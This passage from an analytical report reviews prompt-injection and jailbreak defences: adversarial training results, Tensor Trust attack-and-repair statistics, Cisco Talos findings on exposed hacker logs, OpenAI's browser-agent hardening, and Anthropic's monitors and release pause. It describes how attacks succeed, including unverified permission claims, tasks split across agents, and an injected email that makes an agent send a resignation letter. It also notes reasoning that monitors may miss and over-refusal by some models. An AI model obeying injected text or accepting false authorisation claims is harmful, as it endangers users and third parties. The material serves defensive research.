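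Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability made it easier to attack in readable language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow the attacker's. They found no noticeable loss of ability from the training, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public ranking based on users' preferences.

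Adding the explicit warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had held the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in that test came from the warning. But the warning is hard to use in practice because it tells the model not to reveal private information, and users sometimes want to share their own.

The same study also tested a perplexity filter, which allows a rough comparison with density-based detection. When the filter's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack on Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though the attacker had not adapted it to the filter.

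### Fixed examples and attacks optimised during training

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated twelve language-model defences, including filters and specially trained models, by adapting their attacks to them. Defences for web-browsing agents have since done no better. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, report that adaptive attackers succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

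Three of the twelve defences had trained a model on attacks, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues take this as evidence against training on a set of attacks prepared in advance, but not against adversarial training of language models in general. Mądry and colleagues used a different method for images, in which the defender optimises new attacks against the current model at each step. In Nasr and colleagues' view, only this method has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the optimisation covers.

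Searching for attacks takes far more computation on text than on images, which makes it hard to do during training. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made it practical by running many searches in parallel. For each training example, one language model proposes eight injections, the model being trained responds to them, and another language model scores how far each response obeys the injection. The best injection becomes the starting point for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the strongest injection found. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

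They also changed what the training rewards. Let x be an ordinary input, x′ the same input with an injection, a the answer that does the user's task and b the answer that obeys the injection. The model's preference for a on some input z is

D(z) = log π(a|z) − log π(b|z)

where π(a|z) is the probability that the model gives answer a. Write D₀ for the same quantity in the original, undefended model. A common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

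−log σ( β [D(x′) − D₀(x′)] )

where σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. This measures progress from the original model's behaviour under attack, which was poor. SecPO replaces D₀(x′) with D₀(x), so it measures progress against how the original model behaves with no attack at all.

Suppose the original model's preference is −20 with the injection and 30 without it, and training has raised the new model's preference with the injection to 10. The strength of the next training step is proportional to σ of the negative of the quantity inside the outer brackets. For DPO this is σ(−3), or 0.05, so training on this example has almost stopped. For SecPO it is σ(2), or 0.88, so training continues until the model behaves almost as if the injection were absent.

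The table compares three versions of two open models. The starting point is Meta-SecAlign, which trains on fixed injections with DPO and is one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The figures are the percentage of tasks on which an adaptive attacker succeeded at least once. The genetic search and TAP each had up to 800 attempts at a task. PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to attack the defended one, had up to ten.

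| Model and attacker | Fixed attacks, DPO | Optimised attacks, DPO | Optimised attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, the version in the first column has attack success rates of only 1.8% for Llama and 2.9% for Qwen, compared with 1.4% and 1.8% for the full method. A test with fixed attacks therefore barely distinguishes the two, even though adaptive attackers nearly always defeat the first version and defeat the full method about one time in ten.

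The Llama results support the distinction that Nasr and colleagues draw, but the Qwen results complicate it. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on a fixed set of injections saved from training Llama, rather than optimising new ones against Qwen. This worked almost as well with the new training objective, so a fixed set can be enough if its attacks are strong. With DPO, the saved attacks helped much less against the genetic search and TAP.

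Ordinary performance hardly changed. Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, Llama's average went from 46.9% before any defence to 47.5%, and Qwen's from 88.9% to 89.1%. The protection also carried over to tasks with tools, although the training included no such tasks. Within 800 attempts, the genetic search succeeded on 8.8% of 80 tool tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, which an attacker with something to gain could still easily afford.

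The defence's designers ran these tests. The genetic search and TAP resemble the search used in training, since all three have a language model revise its attempts. They therefore test transfer to related attacks more than to new ones. The defence also assumes that the system tells the model which text to trust. Chen and colleagues say that stronger attacks may defeat their model and that prompt injection is not solved. They add that some commercial models seem to have gained security partly by refusing too many harmless tasks.

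OpenAI has used a related approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a group of defending models together. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dropped when the defenders learned to resist it. The researchers used many defenders because the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks when it faced only one. Defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against an attacker that did not learn.

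OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues put the weaker half of a set of attacks into training and tested on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. On one difficult class of attacks written directly into the chat, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

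When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from a public competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. The test was adaptive, but GPT-Red had also supplied the training examples for GPT-5.6, so an attacker that uses different methods might do better. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

The original competition gives some independent evidence that training matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on 464 people who made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its general ability.

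Protection can also weaken between versions. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on its successor Fable 5, and 8.19% on the minor update that followed. The rise came partly from the update refusing fewer prompts overall, but the model had also become easier to persuade. A defender who tests a patch once and assumes it still works in later versions could miss a change like this.

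## What observation of live attacks and repairs shows

Good data on live attacks are scarce. The best come from an online game. Players who changed their defence after a successful attack roughly halved the success rate of near-copies of that attack. Logs that hackers left exposed show that many hackers get past a model's safeguards with ordinary sentences. Companies describe how they repair their own products but give few figures on how well the repairs work.

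### Attacks and repairs in an online game

Tensor Trust is a browser game that researchers released in 2023 to study prompt injection. Each player guards a virtual bank account with an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction, which the game passes to a language model. The game inserts an attacker's text between the two instructions, and the attack succeeds only if the model replies exactly "access granted". The attacker then takes 5% or 10% of the balance. The owner can read the full text of every attack on the account, which helps them repair the defence but also gives them a working attack to use on someone else.

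Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed the game's records from June 2023 to February 2024. In that time, 3,244 players made about 416,000 attacks on other players' accounts, and 7.9% succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo guarded the account in 78% of the attacks.

They grouped the attacks into families by splitting each text into overlapping runs of five characters. The similarity of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A text joined the most similar existing family if its similarity to that family's first member was at least 0.6, and otherwise started a new one. For example, "access granted" and "access granted now" share 10 of 14 runs, a similarity of 0.71, so they belong to the same family. The phrase "access was granted" shares 8 of 16 runs with "access granted", a similarity of 0.5, so it would start a new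 family. In a prompt of several hundred characters, one extra word changes the similarity very little.

A research assistant who did not know the study's purpose compared 130 pairs of texts, each pair drawn from the same family. In every pair, the texts read as edited copies of each other, and in 98% of pairs they used the same technique. But the texts also shared a technique in 73% of 30 pairs that narrowly missed the threshold. These families are therefore much narrower than the jailbreak families discussed earlier, such as role-play.

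Chen and colleagues counted a breach the first time an attack family broke into an account. Owners returned within a week after only 27% of the 12,531 breaches, but 78% of those who returned changed their defence. Nearly all the changes were rewrites of the instructions.

In 218 cases, the same family attacked the account both before and after the change. Its success rate against the account fell from 54% to 24%. Over the same periods, its success rate against other defenders fell only from 30% to 28%, so the attacks had not simply stopped working in general. The table gives this result and those from other ways of counting.

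| Attacks counted | Success before the change | Success after the change | Other defenders, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, 218 cases with attacks on both sides | 54% | 24% | 30%, 28% |
| The same cases, each weighted equally | 75% | 40% | not given |
| Same family, all breaches followed by a change | 52% | 22% | 25%, 26% |
| The exact text that broke in, all such breaches | 86% | 36% | not given |

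In the 203 cases with enough data for a full comparison, the attack success rate fell 24.5 percentage points more against the repaired account than against other defenders (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2). The size of the drop depended on how closely later attacks had to resemble the original successful attack.

| Similarity required | Extra fall in success (percentage points) | 95% interval |
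|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 6.2 to 29.0 |
| 0.6 | 24.5 | 13.3 to 36.2 |
| 0.8 | 37.8 | 26.9 to 50.1 |
| Same text | 47.4 | 35.9 to 60.9 |

Each row uses a somewhat different set of cases, but across them a repair clearly protects best against the exact attack that prompted it and less well against looser variations, much as the patches in *Rapid Response* did. Here the protection weakens even among nearly identical texts.

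After the repair, the attack family succeeded about as often against the account as against other players. Owners may therefore have replaced an unusually weak defence with an average one without working out why the attack had succeeded.

### Attacks that spread from victim to victim

A repair to one account does not protect the others, and successful attacks spread. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, but only 0.72% of those that had failed. For comparison, Chen and colleagues picked texts that had reached similar players at the same time but never the player in question, and players used 0.03% of these.

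Attackers had first received the text from someone else in 8.9% of all attacks but 23.2% of successful hijacks, meaning attacks that made the model grant access directly. In another 13.8% of successful hijacks, other players had used the text earlier, but there is no sign of how the attacker got it. This is a good argument for sharing patches. A list of known attacks shared among all players could have stopped at least 37% of successful hijacks if attackers had not reworded the blocked texts, although they would surely have tried.

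### What the game cannot settle

Owners chose whether and when to change their defences, and attackers chose whether to return, which can distort the success rates. An attacker who keeps failing may submit fifty versions of a text, each counted as a failure. One who succeeds has less reason to continue, and the game locks a breached account for up to an hour. Weighting each case equally reduces this problem, and the success rate still falls a lot, from 75% to 40%. The comparison with other defenders shows whether an attack was becoming less effective in general, but it can't correct for who chose to repair or who chose to attack again.

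The cases are also unusual. The 218 with attacks on both sides are about 8% of the breaches that led to a change. In the 203 used for the full comparison, the median family made 331 attacks during the week, and the median owner took 16.8 hours to make the change. For all breaches followed by a change, the medians were 37 attacks and 2.9 hours. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about rare attacks or quick repairs.

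The study also has no equivalent of a false positive rate. A defence in Tensor Trust only has to accept one access code, so an owner can tell the model to treat everything else as hostile without blocking any legitimate input. An assistant that reads email has to follow many ordinary requests, so a repair this strict would make it useless.

Unlike the Go experiments, the study also did not test how hard it was to find a different attack on a repaired account. Chen and colleagues suggest running a fixed set of attacks against every revised defence, which would remove the effect of attackers' choices. Searching for new attacks on a random sample of repaired and unrepaired accounts would come closer to answering the main question.

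### What hackers type

Tensor Trust's players had permission to attack each other, and did so for virtual money. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of prompts from people who mostly had no such permission. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave logs on the user's computer, and the hackers had accidentally exposed theirs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

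Talos found that users most often claimed to own the target or to have permission to attack it. Others described the work as a hacking competition or bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. The models usually accepted these claims without proof. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

One operator was building a system to send "privacy policy update" emails to lists of tens of millions of people. The model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up for the service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator replied that the recipients were former users, the model dropped its objection and suggested an innocent reason why the lists carried other companies' names.

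The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus avoided having to argue with the models by dividing their attacks among more than a dozen AI agents and giving each a narrow task, described in neutral words. They broke into several systems, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

Models sometimes refused. In one case, the user switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In another, the model began objecting to a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after writing a working version. Models also often demanded proof of authorisation from some apparent novices who said they were hunting for bugs.

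Detectors that look for unusual text are poorly suited to the attacks in these logs. Administrators type sentences like "this is my own server" every day, so a density score is unlikely to flag them. Training a filter on attacks helps only if attackers and honest users write differently. Talos also found an apparently legitimate researcher whose instructions listed the permitted targets and the reward for each kind of flaw. Talos often could not tell whether a user really had a client's permission.

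In such cases, the useful information is outside the prompt. A system could check whether the user controls the server, for instance by asking them to place a code on it, as some web services already do. To catch attackers who split their work across requests, a detector would need to examine the whole project instead of one request at a time. Filters such as Constitutional Classifiers don't need to know whether a user has permission, because they block certain subjects for nearly everyone. In computer security, that would hinder defenders, who need many of the same tools as attackers.

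Some live attacks do look unusual. Tensor Trust lists five attack texts that especially many of their targets later reused, and three of them contain more than 200 repeats of a single accented letter. A detector could easily catch these three, though a perplexity filter might not, because a long repetition is easy to predict. Another of the five is fluent role-play that tells the model it is a "sentient door".

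The Talos logs cannot show how common each method is. Talos does not report how many logs it collected or how often models refused, and people who leave their logs exposed are probably more careless than the average hacker. The attackers had little reason to try more elaborate methods, since plain claims worked. If models began to check those claims, some attackers would presumably disguise their text, and detectors of unusual text might become more useful.

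### How companies repair deployed systems

In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company describes how it searches for attacks on an agent that operates a web browser for the user. It trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections. The repair cycle runs as follows:

1. The attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
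2. The simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times over.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that succeed, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contains hidden instructions. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent sends the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says the search also found strategies that its human testers had not found and outside reports had not described. In December 2025, OpenAI responded to one new class of attacks by giving all Atlas users a newly trained agent.

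OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read reasoning that the company hides from users. The approach also starts earlier than the patches in *Rapid Response*, which required observing a successful jailbreak first. The procedure is sensible, but OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so its account doesn't show how much safer the browser became. Its later work on GPT-Red gives figures for a similar kind of training, but they come from the company's own tests rather than from attacks on users. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

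In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a more measurable goal, which was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September. A comparison with real outside attackers is better evidence than a description of a procedure, although Anthropic judged the result itself. The comparison also covers only how well Anthropic finds attacks, not whether its repairs hold.

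Anthropic also runs monitors in production that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. They are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only written reasoning can miss more.

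The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* detect forbidden content, but Lindsey mainly wants to catch misbehaviour by the model, whether or not an attacker caused it. The same tools might reveal that an injection has changed what an agent is trying to do, even if the injected text looks ordinary. That would be an advantage over detectors that examine only the input, but the team's judgement suggests nobody should rely on it yet.

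### Holding back a release

A company can also wait to release a model until its filters are better. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company will not make new frontier models generally available until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

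On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would also delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted this. Unlike the release pause, the training delay does not depend on the filters.

Pausing avoids the risk that a patch will come too late. The pause presumably reduces Anthropic's sales, so it is fairly good evidence that the company considers its present filters inadequate for its next models, though it doesn't show how often those filters fail. It is also consistent with the good published results for Constitutional Classifiers, since those tests covered only a few subjects and a more capable model can make each failure more harmful.

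Amodei also proposes laws that would require outside testing and place independent evaluators inside AI companies. He says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. With enough access, they could measure how often filters miss real attacks and how long each repair lasts, which outsiders cannot learn from the companies' descriptions.
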